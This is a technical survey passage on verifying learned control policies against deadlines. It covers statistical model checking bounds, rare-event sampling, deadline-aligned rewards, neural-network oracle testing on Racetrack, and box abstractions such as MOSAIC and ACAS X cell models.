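A hospital may not know which deadline to set. It could simulate the robot for up to 300 steps per rollout and record each arrival time, which gives an estimate for every deadline from 1 to 300. Applying Okamoto's bound to each estimate, with δ divided by 300, would require 46,964 rollouts for a half-width of 0.01.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, or DKW, removes the extra cost. Let F(t) be the probability of arriving within t steps and F̂(t) the share of rollouts that did so. Then

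P(|F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε for at least one t) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The right side is the same as in the two-sided Okamoto bound, so the same 18,445 rollouts are enough to estimate the success probabilities at all deadlines simultaneously to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. On a graph, this is a band of constant width around the estimated curve. A single 5% error probability covers all the deadlines because the estimates come from the same rollouts and F̂ never decreases as t increases.

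The band still holds if the simulator cuts off rollouts at a maximum length M. The tester records M + 1 as the arrival time for every rollout in which the agent fails before arriving or hasn't arrived by time M. This leaves F(t) unchanged for every deadline up to M. For longer deadlines, the lower limit at M still applies, since more time can't reduce the chance of arriving, but the rollouts give no useful upper limit.

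The band also gives limits on the deadline quantile, the shortest deadline that the agent meets with a required probability. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, added this to the tool modes and tried it on a model with 17 billion states, in which a collector draws four coupons at a time until the collection has all 15 kinds. From 100 rollouts, they estimated that finishing with probability 0.3 takes 10 draws, with an interval from 9 to 11. With 1,000 rollouts, the interval ran from 10 to 11.

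The band's constant width is a drawback for strict requirements. With a half-width of 0.01, the band supports a claim of "at least 0.99" only at deadlines that all 18,445 rollouts met. A tester who fixes one deadline in advance does better with a Clopper–Pearson interval.

An even simpler method works for a single high quantile. The tester runs 299 rollouts and uses the slowest arrival time as the deadline. Let q be the true shortest deadline that the agent meets with probability 0.99. The slowest arrival comes before q only if all 299 arrivals do. Each does so with probability below 0.99, so the chance that they all do is less than 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the agent meets this deadline with probability at least 0.99, even though the deadline came from the data. If the agent never arrives in one of the rollouts, the method gives no deadline.

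### Rare failures

Sampling requires many rollouts when the probability of failure is very small. If none of n rollouts fails, the failure probability is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that a robot misses its deadline at most once in a million deliveries therefore takes about three million rollouts without a miss. At one second per rollout, that takes about 35 days on a single machine.

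Estimating such a probability takes even longer. A half-width of 0.01 is useless for a probability of 0.000001, so the tester needs to limit the relative error instead. Getting within 10% of the true value with 95% confidence takes roughly 384 million rollouts, enough to see about 384 failures.

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose a robot misses its deadline only if two independent faults occur, each with probability 0.001. The tester can raise both probabilities to 0.1, so that one rollout in a hundred fails. Each failure then counts as (0.001/0.1)² = 0.0001 of a failure. The average is still one in a million, but about 38,000 rollouts now give the 10% precision. Importance splitting, which the modes tool supports, leaves the probabilities unchanged and makes extra copies of rollouts that get close to failure.

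Both techniques require knowing roughly how failures come about. In long rollouts, the correction factors can also differ enormously, and a few rollouts that the tester never sees may account for most of the true average. The 2024 paper by Budde and colleagues has an example with this structure, where the average depends on a large reward that occurs about once in 1,000 rollouts. With 500 rollouts, a nominal 95% normal interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time. Clopper–Pearson doesn't generally apply to importance sampling, because the results are no longer just successes and failures. The paper leaves sound intervals for rare events to future work.

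### Choices that no policy has fixed

A simulator needs a policy to choose actions. A trained agent supplies one, but questions about the best or worst that any policy could do leave the policy open. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, note that many tools then choose among the available actions at random without telling the user. In the earlier example with "slow", "fast" and "wait", a random choice at each step reaches the goal within three steps with probability 0.758, which is neither the maximum over all policies (0.95) nor the minimum (0).

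D'Argenio and colleagues sample policies as well as rollouts. They represent each policy by a 32-bit number. In every state, the simulator hashes this number together with the state and uses the output to pick an action. The same number always gives the same action in the same state, so the simulator can follow billions of policies without storing any of them. For deadline properties, it can also hash the number of steps left.

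The best policy found this way gives a lower limit on Pmax. It can't give an upper limit, because the sample may have missed a better policy. Even with only 20 states and two actions in each, there are more than a million policies, and perhaps only one is the best.

Comparing many policies also increases the chance of error. Suppose a developer tests 20 saved versions of a learned agent, each with 299 rollouts, and keeps any version with no misses. If every version's probability of meeting the deadline is just below 0.99, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. D'Argenio and colleagues handle this by dividing δ among the policies. With 20 versions, each then needs 597 rollouts with no misses.

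The algorithm in *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) learns while it samples. For each state, action and number of steps left, it stores a lower and an upper limit on the best achievable probability. It tries the action with the highest upper limit, updates the limits from the results, and works back from the deadline as in the exact recursion. It stops when the limits for the starting state are both above or both below the required probability. The algorithm may never stop if the best achievable probability equals the required one, so Wang and colleagues assume that the two differ. Storing the limits also brings back the memory problem, because their number grows with the number of states, actions and steps.

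## 2014 to 2022: sampling the runs of learned policies

*On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!* (David, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) uses simulated runs both to learn a policy and to test the finished one. Its method first finds which choices are compatible with a hard time limit, then learns from simulated runs which of those choices have the lowest expected cost. Members of the same team built the approach into UPPAAL Stratego, a tool they presented in 2015.

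### Learning inside a time guarantee

The paper's example is a job with two stages. The first stage takes between 0 and 100 time units, with every duration equally likely, and costs nothing. The controller then picks one of three ways to finish:

| Option | Time needed | Cost per time unit | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 20 to 140 | 2 | 160 |
| Medium | 60 to 120 | 3 | 270 |
| Expensive | 90 to 100 | 4 | 380 |

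Suppose the job must always finish within 210 time units. The cheap option can take up to 140, so it is safe only if the first stage took at most 70. The medium option is safe if the first stage took at most 90, and beyond that only the expensive option is left. These cases have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the lowest possible average cost is 0.7 × 160 + 0.2 × 270 + 0.1 × 380 = 204.

Always choosing the cheap option would cost 160 on average and miss the limit in 3.75% of runs, which is enough to satisfy a deadline property with p = 0.95. Eliminating the remaining misses adds 44 to the average cost.

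An older program, UPPAAL-TIGA, finds all the safe choices in each situation, meaning those that still guarantee the limit is met for every duration possible in the model, however unlikely. Learning starts by picking among these at random. In each round the program simulates up to 2,000 runs, keeps the lowest-cost ones, and shifts the strategy toward the choices made in them. It then estimates the new strategy's cost from another 2,000 runs. After several rounds without improvement it goes back to random picks, in case it is stuck in a local optimum.

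Every strategy learned this way meets the time limit, because the learner can pick only safe choices. Its cost is estimated by sampling. Three versions of the learner reached estimated costs of 203.7, 205.2 and 206.3 in 31 to 43 seconds, compared with 404.3 for choosing at random. The first figure is below the true minimum of 204, which can only be due to sampling error.

On three small scheduling problems without a time limit, David and colleagues found the same strategies as an earlier exact method in under 70 seconds, while the exact method took 176 to 8,548 seconds. On a large scheduling problem without a time limit, learning cut the average cost from 8,068 to 3,642. Learning saved less on a large problem where the schedule also had to keep the best possible worst-case time, cutting the average cost from 8,059 to 6,307, because that guarantee left less room for savings.

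This approach works only if some strategy meets the deadline even in the worst case. The corridor robot from the earlier example meets a four-step deadline with probability 0.9963, but someone could in principle block it at every step, so no finite deadline is guaranteed and UPPAAL-TIGA would find no safe strategy. Memory is also a limit, because Stratego stores its decisions explicitly, which in the worst case takes memory proportional to the number of states (Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2020, *An efficient statistical model checker for nondeterminism and rare events*).

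### A policy trained for speed can still be late

Most reinforcement learning has no such guarantee and encourages speed through a discount. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal after k steps scores 0.99ᵏ instead of 1. Suppose one policy arrives in 10 steps with probability 0.8 and otherwise needs 100, while another always takes 30:

| | 10 or 100 steps | Always 30 steps |
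|---|---|---|
| Discounted score | 0.797 | 0.740 |
| Average number of steps | 28 | 30 |
| Chance of arriving within 30 steps | 0.8 | 1 |

Training prefers the first policy, which misses a 30-step deadline one time in five. The second never misses it.

A different discount factor wouldn't help. For any factor γ between 0 and 1, γᵏ is a convex function of k, so the first policy's average score is at least γ²⁸, which is more than γ³⁰. The first policy also scores better under a fixed penalty per step, because it takes fewer steps on average.

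The discounted score is the probability of meeting a random deadline. If every step carries a 1% chance that time runs out, an agent that needs k steps arrives with probability 0.99ᵏ. Training with a discount factor of 0.99 therefore prepares the agent for a deadline that comes after about 100 steps on average but could come at any step. A developer who needs the agent to finish by step 30 has to check that deadline separately or change the reward.

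### Rewards that fit the deadline

In 2024, Liu, Lu and colleagues took the second route in *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning*. They call a policy "deadline-safe" if, from every allowed start, it reaches the target within T steps and avoids all unsafe states. They prove that if any policy is deadline-safe, the fastest policies are too. The proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. In the example above, where the outcome varies, the policy with the lower average time is the one that misses the deadline.

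The simplest reward that fits a deadline property is one given at time T if the agent has reached the target. But early in training, an agent may never reach the target, so it gets no reward to learn from. Developers often add a small reward for each step of progress, but an early arrival can then score more than a later one that is still on time.

Liu and colleagues keep the progress reward and take it back afterwards. Suppose the target is three moves away and the deadline is five steps. An agent that goes straight there earns 1 for each of its first two moves and 10 for arriving, then loses 2 in total over the remaining steps. An agent that dawdles and arrives at step five also ends up with 10. In a second version, every run that misses the deadline ends with a total of −10. Without discounting, the expected total is then

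10P − 10(1 − P) = 20P − 10

where P is the probability of meeting the deadline. Maximising the reward now maximises P, and a policy within 1 point of the best possible reward is within 0.05 of the best possible P. The agent's state has to include the time left, the rewards so far and whether it has already arrived, since the next reward depends on all three.

The experiments compared this reward with two others, one derived from a temporal-logic formula that favours early arrival and one based on distance. The tasks were to turn a motor to a given position and to orient a rigid body such as a satellite, while avoiding an unsafe region in both cases. The table gives the percentage of test runs that were deadline-safe.

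| Task | Deadline (steps) | Deadline reward | Temporal-logic reward | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 15 | 86.5 | 76.1 | 5.9 |
| Motor | 20 | 96.7 | 94.8 | 9.4 |
| Motor | 30 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 16.0 |
| Orientation | 15 | 62.7 | 54.0 | 7.0 |
| Orientation | 20 | 81.0 | 70.4 | 7.9 |
| Orientation | 30 | 97.2 | 93.8 | 9.0 |

The deadline reward helped most when time was short. With 30 steps available, an agent that hurries is rarely late anyway.

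Policies still need checking after the reward is improved, since even the best policy for the 15-step orientation task missed the deadline in more than a third of the tests. Liu and colleagues also prove that one learning algorithm comes within a chosen distance of the best possible P with a chosen confidence. They tested this result with a distance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, running the controller from 50 random starts at intervals during training, and reported a peak success rate of 98%. One miss in 50 runs shows only that P is at least about 0.91, with 95% confidence, and choosing the highest of several results weakens that claim further.

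### The network as an oracle

Deep statistical model checking tests a network that somebody else has trained. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) extends a method the group first presented in 2020. The tester describes the environment as an MDP and lets the network choose the actions. At each step, the simulator passes the current state to the network, receives an action, and draws the next state from the probabilities that the MDP assigns to that action. The network is called an "oracle" because the simulator uses its outputs and ignores how it produces them. These rollouts are samples from the induced chain, so the statistics of the previous section apply without change.

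A network can output an action that isn't available in the current state. When this happens, Gros and colleagues move the run to an additional "stalled" state that it can never leave, so it counts as a failure to reach the goal. Using the network's highest-ranked available action instead would have hidden a defect they wanted to measure. However, the test should match the deployed software, because counting stalls as failures may underestimate the success of a robot that falls back on its highest-ranked available action.

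The test problem was Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game. A car drives across a grid from a start line to a goal line, and at each step the agent can change its horizontal and vertical speeds by at most one each. The road is slippery, so with probability 0.2 the car keeps its old velocity. The car crashes if it hits a wall or leaves the grid, and the run ends.

The networks were small, with 15 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and one output for each of the nine possible changes of speed. In training, a car received 100 points for reaching the goal and lost between 20 and 50 for crashing, and the discount factor was 0.99. With larger penalties the cars learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with smaller ones they learned to crash quickly. The reward was a compromise that made training work, which is another reason to test the actual requirement separately.

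Gros and colleagues estimated the probability of eventually crashing and the probability of eventually reaching the goal without a crash, both without a deadline. In a footnote, they mention the probability of reaching the goal within a given number of steps as another property of interest. Their simulator, modes, supports step bounds, according to the 2020 paper by Budde and colleagues, so a deadline check would need only a different query, and its rollouts would be shorter. The experiments cut off runs at 10,000 steps, but that is far too long to serve as a deadline on a map of 30 by 33 cells.

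### What the Racetrack tests found

The tests started the car at rest from each cell of a map and coloured the cell by the estimated probability of a crash. On the smallest map, this probability was below 0.1 from most cells for the best network. On the two larger maps, it was above 0.5 across large areas.

In one test, Gros and colleagues raised the chance that an action fails from 20% to 50% without retraining the network. A low success rate could then have come from the network's policy or from the higher failure rate itself, so they also used the exact model checker mcsta to compute the highest success probability any policy could achieve. The network came close to this optimum only near the goal line. Elsewhere it fell far short, although even an optimal policy couldn't always reach the goal.

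The maps also showed problems that were not visible in average training scores. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, one network's average score rose slightly, but its chance of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 0.25. On a ring-shaped map, a network that always began training from the start line found a route through the bottom half and never learned to drive the top half. Starting each training run from a random point fixed this.

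Developers can feed such results back into training. The Perspicuous Computing project's web page, *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, describes a follow-up method that runs the tests at regular intervals and concentrates further training on the weakest regions. *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Klauck, 2022) covers the integration of the tests into MoGym, a toolbox that uses one formal model both to train an agent and to verify it. Sharing the model prevents accidental differences between the training and verification environments, but any mistake in the model affects both. After repeated retraining and testing, the final agent needs a test with fresh rollouts.

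### When the rollouts stop

Gros and colleagues asked for a half-width of ε = 0.01 with 95% confidence in each cell. Their maps of computing effort show different numbers of rollouts in different cells. A method that fixes the number in advance would use the same number everywhere, so the program must have used the results to decide when to stop.

This also explains how the effort changed during training. Barely trained networks were quick to test because they nearly always crashed, and well-trained ones were quick because they nearly always arrived. Half-trained networks took the longest because they crashed in some runs and arrived in others.

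The paper doesn't specify which stopping rule the program used. If it checked an interval after every rollout, as the Chow–Robbins rule does, the real confidence may have been below 95%. A sound two-stage method would also have used different numbers of rollouts in different cells, so that variation doesn't identify the rule. We therefore can't tell whether the program achieved the 95% confidence it was set to. This hardly matters for a coloured map, where cells with 0.25 and 0.9 look different either way, but it would matter for approving a policy at a threshold of 0.99.

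### Neural controllers against the clock

Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) checked a deadline property in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*. In their first experiment, a small neural network drives a car that is too weak to climb a hill directly and has to build up speed by rolling back and forth. The start position and speed are random, and the property is that the car reaches the top within 4, 7 or 10 seconds. For each deadline, they tested whether the probability of meeting it was below 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

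| Deadline | Probability of reaching the top | Average rollouts per test (thresholds 0.3, 0.6, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | below 0.3 | 34, 9, 4 |
| 7 seconds | between 0.3 and 0.6 | 120, 35, 5 |
| 10 seconds | between 0.6 and 0.9 | 7, 24, 160 |

These are the tests with a nominal error probability of 1%, and each took at most 0.2 seconds on average. Tests needed the most rollouts when the threshold was close to the true probability.

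The paper's text says instead that the last row shows the car meeting a 10-second deadline with probability above 0.9. This can't be right, because extra time can't make arrival less likely. If "true" meant "above the threshold", the car would have more than a 90% chance of arriving within 4 seconds but less than a 30% chance of arriving within 7. The answers are consistent only if "true" means "below the threshold", so the shortest deadline that this car meets with probability 0.9 is longer than 10 seconds.

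The second experiment involved a simulated two-legged robot whose controller has two layers of 400 neurons, too large for the exact tools of the time. The robot had to walk a given distance within 5 seconds without falling, tilting too far or drifting sideways. The reported results make sense only as statements about failure, since otherwise the robot would be more likely to walk the longer distance than the shorter one. On that reading, it succeeded with probability between 0.88 and 0.98 for a distance of 2.4, and between 0.80 and 0.88 for a distance of 3.0. The third experiment tested whether a magnet's control error stayed below a limit for 5 seconds, which is a time-bounded safety property.

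The stopping rule can exceed its permitted error rate when the true probability is close to the threshold. After each batch of rollouts, the algorithm computes a Clopper–Pearson error probability for the answer that the data currently favour, and stops once this is small enough. Zarei and colleagues state that the answer is then correct with the chosen confidence whenever the true probability differs from the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the permitted error is 5%, and the algorithm checks after every rollout. If the first five rollouts all have the same result, the test ends, returning "above" for successes and "below" for failures. Otherwise it continues until, by chance, the results favour one side strongly enough. If the true probability is exactly 0.5, both answers are equally likely. A policy at 0.4999 produces almost the same results, so the test wrongly returns "above"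 almost half the time.

Wald's test avoids this problem by using an indifference region, which Zarei and colleagues wanted to do without. Checking only at planned stages, with δ divided among them, would also be sound. In 2024, Budde and colleagues mentioned another method, Frey's, which calculates in advance how much stricter each check must be, but the calculation becomes very hard somewhere between 100 and 1,000 rollouts.

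Most of the published answers are probably correct anyway, because few of the true probabilities seem to lie close to a threshold. Zarei and colleagues repeated every test 100 times and counted how often the answer agreed with the majority. The worst case was a magnet test with a permitted error of 5%, where 8 of 100 answers disagreed. If the true error rate were 5%, 8 or more answers would be wrong about 13% of the time, so this result doesn't indicate a problem.

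### Many start states at once

In the hill-climbing experiment, only the car's starting state is random. From a given position and speed, the car either always reaches the top within 10 seconds or never does. A probability between 0.6 and 0.9 is therefore the share of random starts that succeed, and it doesn't apply to a car that always starts from the same state.

The Racetrack tests estimated the probability of success separately for each start cell, which exposes weak spots that an average can hide. For example, a network that always fails from 5 of 500 equally likely start cells and always succeeds from the rest has an average success probability of 0.99.

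However, the 95% confidence applies to each cell separately. If each interval is wrong 5% of the time, 25 out of 500 are wrong on average, and at least one is almost certainly wrong. To be 95% confident that all 500 are right, the tester can divide δ by 500, which raises the number of rollouts per cell required by Okamoto's bound from 18,445 to 49,518.

Some claims about many cells don't need this correction. Suppose an inspector approves a policy only if it succeeds in all 299 rollouts from each cell. If the true probability of success is below 0.99 in even one cell, that cell passes less than 5% of the time, so the policy is approved at most that often. But this rule also rejects good policies. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.999 from every cell has a 74% chance of passing in any one cell, but practically no chance of passing in all 500. The inspector would need to run more rollouts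 per cell and allow some failures.

If the inspector instead publishes a list of the cells that passed, errors do accumulate. If 500 cells were all just below 0.99, about 25 would get onto the list by chance.

Testing each start separately also takes a lot of computing time. Gros and colleagues enlarged one map by dividing its cells, up to a model with almost 150 million states. The number of rollouts per cell barely grew, and the time per cell grew only in proportion to the size of the map, because the drives got longer. But there were many more cells to test, and the whole study, which used several networks for each map size, took 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years on a single processor.

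Exact computation gives the probabilities for all start states at once. In these experiments one call to the network took 1 to 4 milliseconds, so calling it once for each of the 150 million states would take 42 to 167 hours. Sampling takes much less computation for a single start state, but the exact method may be faster for covering all of them if the model fits in memory.

Even the complete maps covered only cars that start at rest. A car that enters the same cell at speed may do much worse. When positions and speeds are continuous, as in the hill-climbing task, no finite set of tests can cover every starting state, so a guarantee for a whole region requires an abstraction that treats many states together.

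## 2020 to 2022: finite abstractions of neural policies

An agent that starts from one known state is fairly easy to check, even when positions and speeds are continuous. If every action has two possible outcomes, the agent can be in at most 128 states after seven steps, and the backward recursion gives the exact probability of success on this small Markov chain. But a robot that may start anywhere between 0 and 0.3 metres from a mark has infinitely many starts, each with its own chain. Sampling random starts doesn't cover them all, since the average probability of success can be high even if the robot always fails from a narrow strip.

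An abstraction is a finite model in which each state represents a region of the original state space, so it can cover every starting state. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such models for neural policies with the MOSAIC algorithm. It computes an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps that holds for every starting state in a region. The method needs only small changes to handle deadlines for reaching a goal instead of failure.

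### Boxes instead of states

MOSAIC takes as input the network, a formula for how each action changes the state, and a list of possible faults with their probabilities. In the experiments, the fault was a "sticky" action, which the system carries out twice in one step with probability 0.2.

Each abstract state is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every variable. For a pendulum, a box might contain every state with an angle from 0.1 to 0.2 radians and an angular velocity from −0.5 to 0.

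The algorithm first finds which actions the network picks inside a box. For a given action, it adds a layer to the network so that the output is negative wherever the network picks that action and positive wherever it doesn't. It then computes upper and lower limits on this output over the box. The network always picks the action there if the upper limit is below zero, and never picks it if the lower limit is above zero. If zero lies between the limits, the algorithm cuts the box in half along its longest side and repeats the check on each half. This adapts branch and bound, an optimisation technique that repeatedly splits a region and bounds each part.

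The limits are safe but not exact. The network's hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with 0. If a unit's input x can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, MOSAIC knows only that its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 3, an input of 0 gives an output of 0, but these inequalities allow anything up to 0.75. Splitting a box narrows the range of inputs, which tightens the limits.

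A piece that contains a border between two actions stays undecided however small it gets, so the splitting stops at a chosen precision. To remain sound, a checker must then allow both actions in that piece.

Next, MOSAIC computes a box for each piece that contains every state the agent could reach from it. If x lies between 0 and 0.3 and the action adds 0.4, the new x lies between 0.4 and 0.7. For more complicated formulas, the box may also contain states the agent cannot reach. With sticky actions, each piece has two successor boxes, one for a single execution of the action (probability 0.8) and one for a double execution (probability 0.2).

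The result is an MDP in which each box is a state and each piece of a box is a choice in that state. The policy has already fixed every action, so the choices represent where in the box the agent is, which the states leave out. Taking the maximum over the choices therefore covers the worst position in the box.

MOSAIC builds this MDP outward from the starting boxes for k steps and counts every box that overlaps the failure region as failed. For each starting box, PRISM then computes the maximum probability of failure within k steps, which serves as an upper bound. If the bound for a starting box is too high, MOSAIC splits the box and rebuilds that part of the model. It repeats this until all the bounds are low enough or the boxes are too small to split.

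### Why the bound holds

Let Fₖ(s) be the true probability of failure within k steps from state s, and let F̂ₖ(B) be the maximum that PRISM computes for box B. Bacci and Parker's theorem is that

Fₖ(s) ≤ F̂ₖ(B) for every state s in B

The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, Fₖ(s) is 1 only if s is a failure state. In that case B overlaps the failure region, so B's value is also 1.

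Now suppose the theorem holds for k − 1 steps. If B counts as failed, its value is 1 and there is nothing to show. Otherwise s lies in one of the pieces of B. The network picks the same action everywhere in that piece, so the possible outcomes w and their probabilities f(w) are the same for s as for the piece. Each real successor s_w lies inside the corresponding successor box B_w, and therefore

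Fₖ(s) = Σ f(w) · Fₖ₋₁(s_w) ≤ Σ f(w) · F̂ₖ₋₁(B_w) ≤ F̂ₖ(B)

The last step holds because F̂ₖ(B) is the largest such sum over all pieces of B. Boxes that are far too large make the bound less useful, but the theorem still holds.

### Goals need the opposite bound

A deadline property requires a success probability of at least p, so proving it requires a lower bound rather than an upper bound. To compute one, the checker minimizes over the choices instead of maximizing, and it counts a box as a goal only if the whole box lies in the goal region. If the agent must also avoid failure, any box that overlaps the failure region gets the value 0. The induction then works as before with the inequalities reversed.

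*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) uses the same rules to design controllers that reach a goal while avoiding forbidden regions. The goal cells must lie inside the goal, and the forbidden cell must contain all the forbidden regions.

For example, suppose x starts anywhere in [0, 0.3]. At each step, it grows by 0.4 with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays the same. The goal is to reach x ≥ 1 within a deadline of 3 steps. The table shows where each starting box ends up after one, two and three successful moves.

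| Starting box | One move | Two moves | Three moves | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.3] | [0.4, 0.7] | [0.8, 1.1] | [1.2, 1.5] | 0.512 | 0.896 |
| [0, 0.2) | [0.4, 0.6) | [0.8, 1.0) | [1.2, 1.4) | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| [0.2, 0.3] | [0.6, 0.7] | [1.0, 1.1] | [1.4, 1.5] | 0.896 | 0.896 |

With a single starting box, two successful moves lead to [0.8, 1.1], which lies only partly in the goal. The lower bound doesn't count this box as reaching the goal, so all three moves must succeed, which has probability 0.8³ = 0.512. The upper bound does count it, so two successes out of three are enough, which gives 0.512 + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

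Splitting the region at 0.2 removes the uncertainty. An agent that starts below 0.2 needs three successful moves and arrives in time with probability exactly 0.512. An agent that starts at 0.2 or above needs only two, and its probability is exactly 0.896. If the required probability is 0.8, the policy meets it only from starting positions at or above 0.2.

Applying MOSAIC's rules unchanged to this goal would give 0.896 for the whole region. A tester who took that number as a guarantee would approve starting states from which the agent arrives barely half the time.

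If a program isn't given 0.2 as the right place to cut, it can keep halving the undecided box. It then cuts at 0.15, 0.225, and so on, without ever cutting exactly at 0.2. One small box always remains undecided, but after ten cuts it is only about 0.0003 wide.

### Seven steps in up to an hour

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two standard control tasks. In one, the agent keeps a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right. In the other, called cartpole, it moves a cart to balance a pole on top. The networks had three hidden layers of 64 units.

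MOSAIC reached a horizon of 7 steps on both tasks, while training episodes could last up to 1,000 steps. The pendulum has two variables, and its model had up to about 160,000 states at first and 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement. The analysis took roughly 50 minutes. The cartpole has four variables, and its model had up to about 75,000 states. That analysis took about 30 minutes.

The upper bound on the failure probability was zero for part of the pendulum's starting region, which proves that the policy can't fail from there within 7 steps in the model. Refinement enlarged this part. Elsewhere the bounds are hard to interpret because MOSAIC doesn't compute a lower bound. An upper bound of 0.5 could mean that the policy is dangerous or that the boxes are too coarse.

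### Policies that choose at random

MOSAIC assumes that the network always picks the same action in the same state. Many learned policies instead give each action a probability and draw one at random, and these probabilities can differ between two states in the same box. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) handles this with an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

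Suppose the policy goes left with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5 everywhere in a box, and otherwise goes right. If the chance of success is 0.9 after going left and 0.6 after going right, the overall chance is between 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66 and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. To find the worst case with more successors, the checker can rank them by value, give each its minimum probability, and assign the rest to the worst ones first. For the best case, it can reverse the ranking, as in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

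The 2022 method computes an upper bound on the probability of failure, so it takes the maximum over both the pieces and the probabilities. A goal deadline needs a lower bound on the probability of success, which requires the minimum over both. Bacci and Parker point out that taking the maximum over pieces and the minimum over probabilities doesn't necessarily give a lower bound, since the agent may not be in the piece that gives the maximum.

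Their soundness proof is also by induction and has one flaw, which is easy to repair. It uses the upper end of every probability range at once, and these can add up to more than 1. The proof works if it instead uses the policy's actual probabilities in state s, which lie within the ranges and add up to 1.

To find the ranges, the method bounds the scores that the network's last layer gives each action in a region. The optimisation program Gurobi finds the highest and lowest score of each action, using a binary variable for each ReLU unit to record whether it is active. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, so combining an action's highest score with the lowest scores of all the others gives a safe upper limit on its probability. If a range is too wide, the method splits the region.

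The regions can also have shapes other than boxes. A template is a fixed list of directions for a region's sides. In two dimensions, horizontal and vertical sides give rectangles, and adding diagonal sides gives octagons. Bacci and Parker also tried templates whose directions they chose to match the borders between the policy's actions.

They tested three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing, following another car without hitting it, and balancing a pendulum. In some tests, they saved time by merging each new region into an earlier one that contained it. The table shows some of the upper bounds on the probability of failure.

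| Task | Steps | Shape | Merging | Model states | Failure bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 20 | Rectangle | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball | 20 | Rectangle | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball | 20 | Octagon | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Car | 7 | Rectangle | yes | 10,702 | 0.084 | 85 |
| Car | 7 | Octagon | yes | 6,394 | 0.078 | 60 |
| Car | 7 | Octagon | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
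| Car | 7 | Fitted template | yes | 9,234 | 0.47 | 70 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangle | yes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

The ball rows use the larger of two starting regions. With octagons, the method proved that the policy never fails within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 obtained with rectangles came entirely from the abstraction. A high upper bound is therefore no evidence that a policy is bad. These horizons were typically the longest the method could handle within three hours.

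### Forty seconds to a near collision

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) has the longest horizon of these studies. It checks neural networks that advise an aircraft to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The networks imitate a large lookup table loosely based on ACAS X, a family of real collision avoidance systems. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 units.

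The failure is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues state the property as "eventually" reaching such a state, but one variable counts down from at most 40 seconds until the horizontal distance falls below 500 feet. The property is therefore failure within 40 one-second steps.

In the model, the other aircraft accelerates upward, downward or not at all with equal probability. The aircraft that receives the advice responds one second late, and it accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time after any advice to climb or descend.

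MOSAIC creates new boxes at every step, whereas Katz and colleagues divide the state space into cells and map every successor back onto those cells. The neural network verifier ReluVal finds which advice the network can give in each cell, and the checker uses the worst of it. Each random outcome can lead from one cell into several others, and the checker assigns the outcome's whole probability to the worst of these.

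Always assuming the worst cell can make a bound uninformative. Suppose x grows by 0.45 at each step, the cells are 0.1 wide, and the goal is x ≥ 1.3. An agent that starts in [0, 0.1) always reaches at least 1.35 after three steps. But the first step leads to [0.45, 0.55), which overlaps the cells [0.4, 0.5) and [0.5, 0.6), and the worst case is the lower one. The same thing happens at the next two steps, so the worst-case path ends in [1.2, 1.3), outside the goal. The lower bound on the probability of arriving within three steps is therefore 0, although the true probability is 1.

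Katz and colleagues had the same problem in the other direction. They first tried a smaller version of the model, in which the other aircraft descends at a constant 90 feet per second. With cells fitted only to the borders between different advice, the bound on the collision probability was 1. They then also split cells whose possible successors had very different values:

| Largest allowed difference between successors | Cells | Time | Bound on collision probability |
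|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |

Splitting cells further where different advice led to different risks lowered the bound to 0.0268 and required 12 million cells. Dividing the whole space into the smallest cells would have required 236 million.

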